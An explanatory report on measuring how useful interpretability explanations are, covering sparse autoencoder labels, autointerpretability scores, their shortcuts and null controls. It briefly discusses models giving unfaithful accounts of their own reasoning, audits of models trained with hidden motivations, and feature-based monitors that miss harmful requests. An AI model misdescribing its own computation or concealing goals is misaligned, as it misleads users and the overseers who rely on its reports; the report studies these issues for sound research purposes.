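# Measuring whether explanations from interpretability methods are useful

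## What interpretability explanations are and what it means for one to be useful

Interpretability is the study of what AI models learn and why they behave as they do. It is needed because developers choose how a neural network learns but not what it learns, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) put it in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*. Training produces billions of numbers that nobody wrote by hand. Interpretability methods turn some of those numbers into things a person can read, such as a phrase, coloured text or a paragraph. In this report, an explanation is any output of such a method that is meant to show why a model behaves as it does or what some part of it represents.

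AI companies already use explanations when they check a model for hidden faults before release. Whether the explanations help is an empirical question, and it is hard to answer because an explanation can be readable and convincing but still wrong.

### The kinds of explanation

A language model consists largely of simple units called neurons, each of which outputs a number. The numbers a model computes internally while it processes a text are its activations. Describing what each neuron responds to often fails to explain a model, because one neuron can respond to several unrelated patterns. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Bricken and colleagues hypothesized that models represent more patterns than they have neurons by giving each pattern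 its own combination of neurons. Such a combination is a direction in the space of activations, and a direction or unit that responds to some pattern in the input is called a feature.

The standard tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary:

activation ≈ constant + (strength of feature 1 × direction 1) + (strength of feature 2 × direction 2) + …

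Training penalises the SAE both for reconstructing the activation badly and for using many features at once, so almost all the strengths are zero for any given input. Bricken and colleagues split 512 neurons into 4,096 features this way. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from the AI company Anthropic, with dictionaries of up to about 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token (a word or piece of a word). One feature's strongest activations are nearly all on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, so its label is "Golden Gate Bridge". A person or another language model, not the SAE, writes the label after looking at texts on which the feature is active.

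A heat map explains a single decision by colouring each part of the input according to how much it mattered to the output. If a classifier rates the review "slow to start but superbly acted" as positive, the map might show "superbly" in dark red and everything else pale. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, treat such a map as a testable claim that erasing the dark words should change the decision and erasing the pale ones should not.

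Newer methods produce free text. An activation oracle is a language model fine-tuned to accept another model's activations as input and answer questions about them. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example in which the oracle receives three activations from a film review and has to say whether the sentiment is positive. A harder test uses models that play the game Taboo, each of which steers the user towards a secret word without using it. The oracle recovered the word "tree" from the activations of one such model. Its accuracy across all the Taboo models was 21%, compared with 4% for the best earlier tool that reads a model's internals.

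A natural-language autoencoder describes an activation without being asked a question about it. One model writes a paragraph describing the activation, and a second model tries to rebuild the activation from that paragraph alone. Training rewards the pair for a close match. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 the opening line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and read the activation at the end of the line. The resulting paragraph mentioned rabbits repeatedly, although the model had not yet begun the next line, which would end in "rabbit". They then changed the rabbit references to mouse references and used the difference between the two versions to adjust the activation, which changed the model's rhyme about half the time. The original paragraph also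 quoted a phrase that was not in the prompt, about wearing a white jacket.

The easiest way to get an explanation is to ask the model. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that when researchers asked Claude how it had added 36 and 59, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. But when they traced the computation inside Claude, they found two parallel paths, one estimating the sum and the other working out its last digit.

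### Faithful, plausible, useful

Claude's explanation of how it does arithmetic reads well but misdescribes the model. Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model does, from plausibility, which is how convincing it looks to a reader. An explanation is useful if it helps someone do a task better. An explanation can have any one of these properties without the other two.

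The addition story is only plausible. Someone who used it to predict where Claude's sums go wrong would look for carrying errors, but the computation Anthropic traced has no carrying step.

A complete printout of a model's activations is faithful, since it records what the model computed about as accurately as possible. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call such lists of raw numbers opaque to a human reader, and a reader who can't understand them is neither persuaded nor helped.

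An explanation can be useful even if it doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with a thought experiment in which a heat-map system highlights random content words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. The highlighted text has no bearing on the model's answer. But users trust the model more when the map looks sensible and less when it highlights punctuation, so they make better decisions with the maps than without them.

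Unfaithful maps are useful only as long as good-looking maps happen to coincide with right answers, and nothing in the explanation would warn the user if that stopped. How much faithfulness matters also depends on what the explanation is for. Jacovi and Goldberg's other example is a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and assumes the explanation is the model's real reasoning. The reasons themselves carry legal weight there, so a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind.

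These distinctions limit what a study can measure. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by looking at an explanation, since anyone who already knew how the model worked would not need one. Human ratings of quality therefore measure plausibility. Better performance by users does not establish faithfulness either, as the punctuation maps show. That leaves indirect tests, such as erasing words, but these rest on differing assumptions, so the results can change with the test, task or model. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem for this reason. Jacovi and Goldberg recommended asking how faithful a method is on a given task or range of inputs, rather than simply whether it is faithful, because every explanation simplifies and a counterexample will always turn up.

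Models' explanations of themselves deserve particular suspicion. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that training favours plausible explanations over faithful ones, and conjectures that training on human feedback is partly responsible. The argument was about the models of 2024, but the addition example from a year later fits it.

### Useful to whom, for what, compared with what

Whether an explanation is useful depends on who is using it and how much time they have. Barez and colleagues note that an explanation that is clear to an interpretability researcher may be opaque to an expert in the field where the model is used, and vice versa. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) contrast a clinician at a bedside, who has to understand an explanation quickly, with a scientist who can spend days on one.

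The same information can even be useful for one task and harmful for another. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a review of 138 studies, gives the example of the part of a model's activations that encodes which language a text is in. Engineers strengthen this part to control the language of a model's replies, but remove it when building a search system that should match documents by meaning across languages, because it interferes with that matching.

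Then there is what the user already has. The usual measure of usefulness is uplift, performance on a task with the explanation minus performance without it. For a task in which people predict what a model will do, Barez and colleagues write it as a difference of two probabilities:

uplift = P(correct prediction with explanation) − P(correct prediction without explanation)

If people predict the model correctly 70% of the time with explanations and 62% without, the uplift is 8 percentage points. Uplift is negative when explanations mislead or distract people enough to make their predictions worse. For debugging, Barez and colleagues count repaired errors instead of correct predictions. Uplift can be calculated the same way for any task where success is clearly defined.

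Most of the difficulty in measuring whether an explanation is useful lies in deciding what to compare it with. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes an experiment in which an auditor had to find the hidden motivation that researchers had trained into a model. The auditor succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with natural-language autoencoders and under 3% of the time without them. Because the auditor in the comparison could use other interpretability tools, the improvement of at least 9 points is over those tools, not just over guesswork.

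Other comparisons are less demanding. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tracked their method during training with tests such as whether its paragraphs reveal a user's occupation, and they acknowledge that a language model with the full input text would probably score high on all of them. Activation oracles raise a related problem, which *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) calls text inversion. The oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text from an activation and answer from that. Its answer can be correct but useless to an investigator who already has the text. For that investigator, the comparison without explanations should use a transcript-only baseline, a predictor that sees the model's conversation but no interpretability output.

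### Three levels of evaluation

Measuring uplift on real work is slow and costly, so researchers often measure something else. Doshi-Velez and Kim sorted the options into three levels.

*Application-grounded evaluation* tests a method with real users doing real tasks. If a method is meant to help doctors diagnose patients, researchers have doctors use it to make diagnoses and count the errors. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend also measuring how well explanations written by people help others with the same task, as an additional baseline. This level of evaluation directly tests whether a method achieves its goal, but for a long time few researchers in language processing attempted it. The survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) attributed this to the time such studies take and to their being specific to one application.

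*Human-grounded evaluation* tests explanations on people using a simplified task, so that lay participants can replace specialists. In forward simulation, a participant sees an input and an explanation and predicts the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In counterfactual simulation, the participant predicts how an edit to the input would change the output. Doshi-Velez and Kim describe a version in which the participant instead identifies an edit that would produce a desired output. They also list forced choice, in which participants pick the better of two explanations. By Jacovi and Goldberg's reasoning, forced choice measures plausibility, so two human-grounded studies can measure different things.

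*Functionally-grounded evaluation* involves no people. It uses a formal proxy for an explanation's quality, such as how few features the explanation involves or how well a language model can predict a feature's activations from its label. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought this most appropriate once experiments with people had validated the proxy, but also acceptable for immature methods or where human experiments would be unethical. They left as an open problem which proxies suit which real tasks. They proposed a large table with tasks as rows, methods as columns and measured performance in each cell, but acknowledged that it would be expensive because each cell needs an evaluation in a real application.

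The 2017 scheme was based on the assumption that the user is human. In their auditing work, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use an AI agent as the investigator, which makes trials easier to repeat. However, a result about usefulness to an AI auditor needs separate confirmation before anyone applies it to people.

### Reliability and validity

Any of these measurements can be unreliable or invalid. A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives nearly the same result, and valid if it captures what it is meant to capture. Suppose a person who weighs 66 kg steps on a bathroom scale three times in a minute, and it reads 70.2, 70.1 and 70.2 kg. The scale is reliable but not valid. More readings won't reveal the error, because it is about the same every time. Detecting it requires a comparison with something else, such as a known weight.

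If a scale reads 61, then 75, then 68 for the same object, at most one reading can be right, and the user cannot tell which. This is why validity requires reliability. In classical test theory, reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences rather than random error, and a score's correlation with anything else cannot exceed the square root of its reliability. A score with a reliability of 0.49 can therefore correlate at most 0.7 with what it is supposed to measure. Averaging several noisy readings helps, but the average must then be reliable.

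Interpretability researchers can check reliability by, for instance, rerunning a method with a different random seed or asking a second rater. Neither check would catch the problem with the Golden Gate Bridge label. When Templeton and colleagues had a language model rate how well texts fitted the label, the texts with strong activations fitted very well. But weaker activations are far more common, and *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that by the same ratings the median text on which the feature is active has nothing to do with the bridge. A score based only on the strongest activations could be high every time and still mislead readers about what the feature usually responds to.

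Whether a measure is valid also depends on what it is used for. An accurate scale is a valid measure of weight but a poor measure of fitness. Likewise, a score may be a good measure of how well a label predicts activations but a bad measure of how much the label helps anyone.

### From a score to an outcome

When a researcher reports a high score as evidence that a method is useful, the argument has three steps. The first is that a high score implies a good label, one that is true of the feature across its whole range. The second is that a person or AI who reads a good label understands the model better, meaning they can predict it better than before. The third is that this understanding leads to a better outcome, such as an auditor finding a planted fault or a doctor overruling the model in the right cases.

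Each step needs its own evidence, but even good evidence for each step does not establish that high-scoring labels help readers. Suppose scores correlate 0.7 with label quality, and label quality correlates 0.7 with readers' understanding. Both would be strong results, but the correlation between scores and understanding could still be zero, because the aspects of label quality that the score reflects may not be the ones that help readers. To know whether high-scoring labels help, someone has to measure both scores and understanding on the same labels.

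## Scoring a label by how well it predicts activations

A good label should let someone who has never seen a feature's activations guess which texts the feature is active on. To measure this, researchers give the label to a language model, called the scorer, and compare its guesses with the real activations. The result is an autointerpretability score. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) describes such scores as the main tool for assessing how interpretable SAE features are.

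### From activations to a label to a score

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at the AI company OpenAI introduced this method in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023). They used GPT-4 to label every neuron in GPT-2, a much smaller model. They showed GPT-4 the texts that activated each neuron most, along with the activation at each token, and GPT-4 wrote a short label. A separate copy of GPT-4, which saw the label but not the activations, then predicted the neuron's activation at each token of a test text. The score was the correlation between the predicted and the real activations.

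Most labels scored poorly. OpenAI reported that just over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons had labels scoring at least 0.8, and that most of those neurons were not very interesting. Bills and colleagues also devised a stricter test, which Atkinson and Feucht (2024) describe in *Automated Interpretability*. It replaces the neuron's activations with the predicted ones while the model runs and measures how much the model's output changes. Because this took a lot of compute, Bills and colleagues mostly relied on the correlation, which agreed reasonably well with the stricter test.

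The scores are low partly because many neurons respond to several unrelated patterns, which a short label cannot cover. SAE features are easier to label, but a single SAE can have millions of them. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built a pipeline for that scale. They ran a model on 10 million tokens of text and recorded where each feature was active. For each feature, the explainer, Llama 3.1 70B, received 40 short passages with the active tokens marked. One feature was active in passages such as "want to quickly circle back" and "were forced to retreat", and the explainer's label described words for movement or change, often a return or reversal. The scorer then received this label with a mix of other passages and predicted which of them activated the feature. These passages should be new, because otherwise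 a label that only listed the explainer's examples would score perfectly.

Writing the labels cost about $200 per million features. Scoring them cost more, so Paulo and colleagues looked for cheaper tests than the one Bills and colleagues had used.

### Simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity

*Simulation* is the original test, in which the scorer predicts a number for every token. The score is the Pearson correlation between the true activations x and the predictions y:

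r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²]

Here x̄ and ȳ are the averages. A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in proportion to the activations, and guessing would give a score of 0. Suppose the true activations on five tokens are 0, 0, 8, 2, 0 and the scorer predicts 0, 0, 10, 0, 0. Both lists average 2. The products of the deviations sum to 60, and the squared deviations sum to 48 and 80, so r = 60/√(48 × 80) ≈ 0.97.

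The scorer missed the weak activation and still got a nearly perfect score. If it had predicted only the weak activation (0, 0, 0, 10, 0), the correlation would have been exactly 0. Simulation scores therefore depend mostly on the strongest activations. They also don't depend on the scale of the predictions, since predicting 1 instead of 10 for the third token would leave r unchanged.

Paulo and colleagues argued that a label should first separate texts that activate the feature from texts that do not, because an SAE feature is inactive on almost all text. In *detection*, the scorer reads whole passages and judges whether each one activates the feature. If it correctly classifies 9 of 10 active passages and 7 of 10 inactive ones, its balanced accuracy is the average of the two rates, (0.9 + 0.7)/2 = 0.80. Some papers instead report the probability that the scorer ranks a random active passage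 above a random inactive one. Random guessing gives 0.5 on either measure.

An accuracy of 0.80 is less impressive than it sounds because the test has equal numbers of active and inactive passages. Suppose that in ordinary text the feature is active in one passage out of 1,000. Among 100,000 passages, a scorer with the same error rates would pick out 90 of the 100 active ones, along with 29,970 inactive ones. Only 0.3% of the passages it picked would activate the feature.

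*Fuzzing* tests whether a label identifies the right tokens. The scorer sees passages with some tokens marked and judges whether the marks fit the label. EleutherAI, the research group behind the pipeline, made the incorrect examples by marking random tokens on which the feature was inactive. Scoring 100,000 features with Llama cost roughly $600 to $700 by either fuzzing or detection, compared with $3,600 or more by simulation.

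The same label can do well on one of these tests and badly on another. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature labelled as verbs that link a subject to additional information. The label scored 0.90 on fuzzing, because the scorer recognised a marked "is" as fitting it, but only 0.43 on detection, because many passages contain such a verb and the label doesn't specify which ones activate the feature. Another label, for web addresses containing query parameters, scored 0.97 on fuzzing but 0.19 on simulation. The scorer could tell a marked link from marked ordinary words, but could not tell which part of the link activated the feature. Across 800 labels, the rank correlation was 0.75 between simulation and fuzzing and 0.44 between simulation and detection.

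*Purity* starts from the activations instead of the label, and measures whether a feature's strong activations are exclusive to the concept the label names. *FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) collects natural texts with a range of activation levels and has a language model rate whether each text expresses the concept clearly, partly or not at all. It discards the partial cases, ranks the rest from strongest activation to weakest, and calculates average precision. For each text that expresses the concept, this means finding the share of texts up to and including that one that express it, then averaging these shares. If the concept appears in the first, second and fourth of five texts, the shares are 1, 1 and 3/4, and purity is 0.92. If it appears only in the last three, purity is 0.48.

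Puri and colleagues applied this measure to published labels for neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. The labels came from an explainer tuned to produce high simulation scores. Many labels with high simulation scores had low purity, and purity was lower among the top 10% by simulation score than in the whole sample. Selecting labels by simulation score would therefore have favoured neurons that also responded strongly to something the label left out.

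### Labels that are too broad or too narrow

EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that is active on the word "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word stop" is too broad. It covers the texts that activate the feature (high recall), but many texts that fit it do not activate the feature (low precision). The label "stop after don't" is too narrow, with high precision but low recall. The texts that researchers put in the test determine whether a score reveals either fault.

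A detection test of the broad label might use ten active passages and ten random inactive ones. Random passages rarely contain "stop", so the scorer will probably get all 20 right. If the researchers replace the random passages with ten inactive ones that mention bus stops and full stops, the scorer will wrongly accept all ten, and balanced accuracy will drop from 1.0 to 0.5 even though the label and the feature are the same. Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that random inactive passages cannot show whether a feature responds to a token everywhere or only in a particular context, and that this matters more as SAEs grow and features become more specific.

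The obvious remedy is to use inactive passages that resemble the active ones. EleutherAI experimented with taking them from passages that activate features with directions close to that of the feature being tested. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) proposes *discrimination scoring*, which finds the features whose sets of active texts are most similar to the target feature's and checks whether the label fits the target's texts better than theirs. For labels that several features share, the paper also suggests dividing the detection score by the number of features with that label, which takes less computation. A score of 0.9 for a label shared by three features would become 0.3.

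Testing a label only on a feature's strongest activations can hide that the label is too narrow. If the strongest activations of the "stop" feature all follow "don't", the test will never include "won't stop", and the narrow label will look perfect. To avoid this, Paulo and colleagues drew ten test passages from each tenth of the activation range. The explainer's examples matter for the same reason. For one feature, an explainer given only the strongest activations described a buffer that separates or protects things. Given examples from the whole range, it also mentioned zones, cushions, "buff" and the television character Buffy, and detection accuracy rose from 0.74 to 0.93.

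But showing the explainer the whole range can also make a label worse. For a feature whose strongest activations were on text about food and leftovers, the mixed examples led the explainer to produce a vague label about words near prepositions and articles. That label scored 0.54 on detection, compared with 0.89 for the label based on the strongest examples. Sampling from the whole range gave higher scores on average, but this case is a reason to generate labels both ways and keep the better one.

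Even labels with excellent scores can predict activations that don't occur and miss ones that do. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) re-examined the labels from Bills and colleagues' work that GPT-4 had scored highest, covering the top 0.6% of neurons. The labels had a precision of 0.64 and a recall of 0.50 when used to predict whether a neuron was active. This means that about a third of the activations they predicted were wrong, and they missed half of the real ones.

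Another way to catch a broad label is to have a language model write new texts from it and see whether they activate the feature. Puri and colleagues call this measure clarity. One of their features responds to the expression "under someone's belt", but its label was just "belt". The label had high purity because the texts that strongly activated the feature did mention belts, but it had low clarity because newly written texts about belts did not activate the feature.

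### The choice of scorer

Bills and colleagues used GPT-4 as both explainer and scorer, and Paulo and colleagues mostly used Llama for both. Two copies of a model share the same associations and blind spots, so a label might score well because the model reads an odd phrase in a way that a person would not. Bills and colleagues considered an extreme version of this problem, in which labels predict activations through wording that people cannot interpret, and checked that people also preferred the higher-scoring labels. Using a different model as the scorer is an easier precaution, though models trained on similar text may still share some associations.

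A score also depends on how capable the scorer is. Paulo and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave higher simulation scores on average than Llama did for the same labels, and that smaller scorers gave lower detection and fuzzing scores. A low score can therefore mean that the scorer failed to use a good label. This also makes it hard to compare scores from papers that use different scorers, and the variation between runs that van der Ben and colleagues measured adds to the difficulty. A high score doesn't prove that a label is good, because *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) found that the way researchers construct test items can let a simple rule do well without using the label.

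### Feature sensitivity

All these tests check only whether the label fits the feature, but the feature itself may be patchy. A feature that is active only on texts about watermelons, but misses many of them, will get the label "watermelon" and probably a high detection score, because a random sample of inactive passages will seldom include the watermelon texts it missed.

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured sensitivity without using labels. They gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 passages that activated a feature and asked for ten new texts of the same kind. A feature's sensitivity is the share of the new texts that activate it. Leaving out the label makes the result easier to interpret, because when a feature fails to activate on the new texts, the fault probably lies with the feature and not with a label that may be wrong.

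Tian and colleagues applied the test to a large SAE for Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google. Of 1,347 features with autointerpretability scores of at least 0.9, 82 (6%) were active on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. The true figure for the SAE could be higher, because they had excluded nearly 80% of the features they sampled, mostly for being too rare or not responding to shortened versions of their own examples. They note that these exclusions may favour simpler features.

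To check whether the new texts were of the same kind, Tian and colleagues asked people to compare texts that had failed to activate a feature with texts that had activated it, without telling them which was which. The raters judged 79% of the failed texts indistinguishable from the feature's examples, only slightly fewer than the 83% they judged indistinguishable among texts that had activated it. The model was apparently responding to some difference that the raters could not see.

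Sensitivity matters most when someone wants to use a feature as a detector. An auditor who monitors a "harmful request" feature may see it activate only on harmful requests and conclude that requests that don't activate it are probably harmless. But if the feature's sensitivity is 0.5, it would miss about half of the harmful requests. Average sensitivity also fell as SAEs grew wider, so a wider SAE doesn't necessarily provide better detectors.

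### Rebuilding an activation from free text

Natural-language autoencoders need a different score, because they describe one activation at a time and there is no feature whose activity a scorer could predict. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues instead score the model that rebuilds the activation, the reconstructor, by the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − (average squared error of the rebuilt activations) / (average squared error of always guessing the mean activation)

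If always guessing the mean gives an error of 1.0 and the reconstructor's error is 0.3, FVE is 0.7. Perfect reconstruction gives an FVE of 1. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both models on ordinary summaries of text, which gave an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4. They then trained the models further to improve the reconstruction, and the finished systems reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This objective doesn't require the text to be true or even readable, so the two models could in principle develop a private code. To look for one, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. FVE dropped only slightly, so the reconstructor seems to rely mainly on the ordinary meaning of the text. But the descriptions contained many false claims about the input, and the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training even as reconstruction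 improved.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that this should be expected. Reconstruction tests whether a text contains enough information to identify an activation, and a text can do that without describing the activation correctly, just as a shelf mark identifies a library book without describing its contents. An early result from Chalnev, who independently developed a similar method, fits their argument. In that test, cited in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the descriptions identified the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Chalnev took this mostly as confirmation that the training cycle worked, not that the descriptions were good. Simple classifiers trained directly on the activations sorted the same activations into categories better than the descriptions did.

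The reconstructor provides only weak evidence about whether any single claim is true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims one at a time and found that deleting a true claim hurt reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was clear only on average. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) describes a failure in which reconstruction depends on the wording of a phrase even though what the phrase says is false. Deleting such a phrase would lower the score, so the phrase would wrongly appear to be well supported.

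A high FVE can also hide what the reconstruction leaves out, because FVE gives the most weight to whatever varies most. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) shows this for SAEs, which researchers score with the same formula. In Qwen 2.5 7B, about 99.9% of the variation in activations lay along a single direction. An SAE that captured this direction explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variation outside it unexplained. It is less clear how much this affects natural-language autoencoders, since Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first rescale activations to the same length. Still, an FVE of 0.8 does not mean that a description covers 80% of what a reader would want to know. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) adds more direct tests, such as whether a description reveals the native language of an English essay's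 writer.

### How a score supports a claim

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, rely on an autointerpretability score for one of their main claims. They trained a small language model on children's stories and allowed only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each of its main processing blocks to be active at a time. They expected this to force each neuron to specialise. For each of 100 random neurons, GPT-4o-mini wrote a label from the neuron's strongest activations, then used the label to classify 20 new texts, ten that activated the neuron and ten that didn't. The average accuracy was 0.866, compared with 0.605 for a "dense" model that predicted text equally well but had no limit on active neurons.

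The scorer was right about roughly 17 texts out of 20 instead of 12. Korznikov and colleagues call this a 43% improvement, but guessing would already score 0.5, and the sparse model's advantage over chance is about three and a half times as large. The 95% confidence intervals, 0.82 to 0.91 and 0.55 to 0.65, are far apart. A dense model with as many neurons as the sparse one scored only 0.667, so extra neurons alone do not explain the result.

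The test has several of the weaknesses described above. The same model wrote and scored the labels, the explainer received only the strongest activations, and the active test texts were also weighted towards strong ones. These choices could favour the sparse model even though all the models went through the same procedure. Its neurons are active so rarely that a random inactive text will probably look nothing like an active one, whereas a dense neuron may be active on a large share of texts, which would make its active and inactive texts harder to tell apart. Repeating the comparison with inactive texts that resemble the active ones would show how much of the gap comes from this difference.

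The score matters beyond this comparison because Korznikov and colleagues propose the sparse model as a reference for testing other interpretability methods. The model's design fixes exactly which neurons are active and what each one contributes, so a method that claims to recover those contributions can be checked without the score. But the claim that each neuron stands for a single concept people can understand depends on the score of 0.866 and on the researchers' inspection of 20 neurons. If the labels hold only for strong activations, a method could recover the neurons perfectly and its users would still misread what those neurons do.

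## Checking that a score depends on the label and the model

A label can get a high score for reasons unrelated to the label. To check for this, researchers use a null control, in which they remove what the score is supposed to measure, repeat the test and see whether the score falls. If the score stays the same, it isn't measuring what they removed. An autointerpretability score should fall when the label is wrong. If researchers cite the score as evidence of what a model has learned, it should also fall when the model has learned nothing.

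Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) set the precedent for this check in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They tested heat maps that explain image classifiers by replacing the classifiers' weights with random numbers, or training the classifiers on randomly assigned categories, and checking whether the maps changed. Some methods produced much the same map regardless, as an edge detector would, and only two passed both tests fully, according to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023). The outcome can depend on how researchers set up the control. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) notes that some of the methods that failed pass a later version of the test with several objects in each image.

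### Removing the label

Fuzzing tests whether marked tokens fit the label, but the code that places the marks can give away the answer. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Xupeng Chen examined fuzzing results stored on Neuronpedia, a public website of features and their labels. In an active passage, the site's code marks only tokens whose activation is at least 30% of the passage's maximum. In an inactive passage, it marks as many tokens as the active passages have active tokens on average, counting weak ones and rounding up. Inactive passages therefore tend to have more marks.

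Suppose a feature responds strongly to "stop" and weakly to the word after it. The test items might look like this, with marked tokens in bold:

| Passage | Active tokens | Marks | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| please don't **stop** now | 2 | 1 | active |
| they won't **stop** here | 2 | 1 | active |
| **rain** fell all **night** | 0 | 2 | inactive |
| she **sold** the **car** | 0 | 2 | inactive |

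Someone who had never seen the label and could not read English would get all four right by answering "active" whenever a passage has one mark. The same rule would also get every answer right in one stored run for a GPT-2 feature, where all 20 active passages had one mark and all five inactive ones had two.

Across 1,001 runs for 500 random GPT-2 features, inactive passages had 3.6 marks on average and active ones 1.9. Chen tried a rule that labels a passage active unless it has exactly as many marks as the code gives to inactive passages. Its balanced accuracy was 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models used as scorers. The comparison is not quite fair, because Chen built the number of marks in inactive passages into the rule.

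A second rule, which isn't told which passages are active, answers "active" for any passage with fewer marks than the maximum in its run. On 500 features that Chen had not used to find the rule, it scored 0.902, compared with 0.844 for the scorers. On Gemma 2 2B, for which only 27 stored runs were available, the difference was too uncertain to show which did better. Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen rebuilt them by running a published version of the code, which also reproduced the order of the passages in every stored run.

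Other pipelines have similar cues. The current version of EleutherAI's code always marks the same position in inactive passages, and a rule that checks only that position scores 0.978. Simulation tests are affected too. Neuronpedia cuts its passages so that the strongest activation usually falls on the middle token. Predicting 1 for that token and 0 for the others gives an average correlation of 0.73. In a sample of 400 neurons from Bills and colleagues' data, predicting 1 throughout the five texts with the strongest activations and 0 elsewhere gives 0.23, compared with 0.16 for GPT-4 using the labels. Varying a pipeline's settings, as van der Ben and colleagues did, would not reveal a cue that is present under every setting.

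These results don't show that the scorers count marks. When Chen reassigned the marks so that active and inactive passages had equal numbers, the counting rule's accuracy dropped to 0.499, which is chance. The accuracy of Llama 3.1 70B changed by only 0.001, so it apparently wasn't relying on the number of marks. But nobody could have known this from its original score, because a rule that ignored the label could score higher.

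A more direct check is to give the scorer the wrong label. A scorer may do badly with a blank label simply because it isn't used to one, so shuffling labels between features is better than leaving them blank. Chen tested two scorers this way on new passages cut from web text at random positions, which removed the middle-token cue. Both were clearly using the labels. Jev, a commercial model that chooses from a list of answers instead of writing text, had an average simulation score over 49 features of 0.331 with the right labels and 0.013 with shuffled ones. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, scored 0.194 and 0.019 on the same passages.

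Chen proposes treating a score as evidence about a label only if the scorer beats every label-free rule that the researchers tried on the same items, and no longer does so when the label is shuffled.

These results cast doubt on the absolute values of published scores, but they do not show that published rankings are wrong. If a shortcut added 0.2 to every feature's score, a score of 0.85 would overstate the label's quality, but the features would stay in the same order. Absolute scores also depend on details such as passage length. Shortening the passages from 64 to 17 tokens raised Jev's average score by 0.08 with the same labels.

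The evidence on rankings is reassuring but limited. Jev ranked the 49 features similarly on Neuronpedia's passages and on the new ones, with a rank correlation of 0.73. Paulo and colleagues had reported a fuzzing gap of 0.03 between two SAEs of different sizes. Chen rescored both SAEs and found that removing the mark cues changed the gap by only 0.004. However, Chen's test for distorted rankings may be too weak to detect a problem. When Chen planted a position cue in the passages for half of the features, the test failed to detect it in all 200 attempts.

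### Removing the trained model

Even a score that depends on the label may not be evidence of anything the model learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), using Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. They compared the trained models with versions that had random weights. As a control that should fail, they also ran the trained model on noise, replacing the vector that normally represents a token with new random numbers each time the token appeared.

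Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on every version. For 100 random features from each SAE, Llama 3.1 70B wrote labels and tested them by fuzzing. The trained and random models got similar scores, while the noise version scored at about chance. The paper shows 16 example features from each version of the largest model. The fuzzing score for these examples is the probability that the scorer ranks a correct item above an incorrect one. It averages 0.85 for the trained model, 0.49 for the noise version, 0.87 for a model with entirely random weights, and 0.87 for one that kept only its trained word vectors.

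Features in the random models were mostly active on one token or a few. One was active on the ampersand and scored a perfect 1.0, and another was active on "vegetables" and scored 0.96. In the trained model, features in later layers tended to cover more varied tokens, such as numbers used as identifiers in formal documents. Features like these are harder to describe in a short label, and scores fell in the later layers of the largest trained model.

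Heap and colleagues quantified the difference by calculating the entropy of each feature's activation over the vocabulary. Entropy is close to zero if a feature is active on a single token and higher if its activation is spread over many. In the random models, features with higher entropy generally scored worse. Only the trained model had features with both high entropy and high scores, and the average score does not show this.

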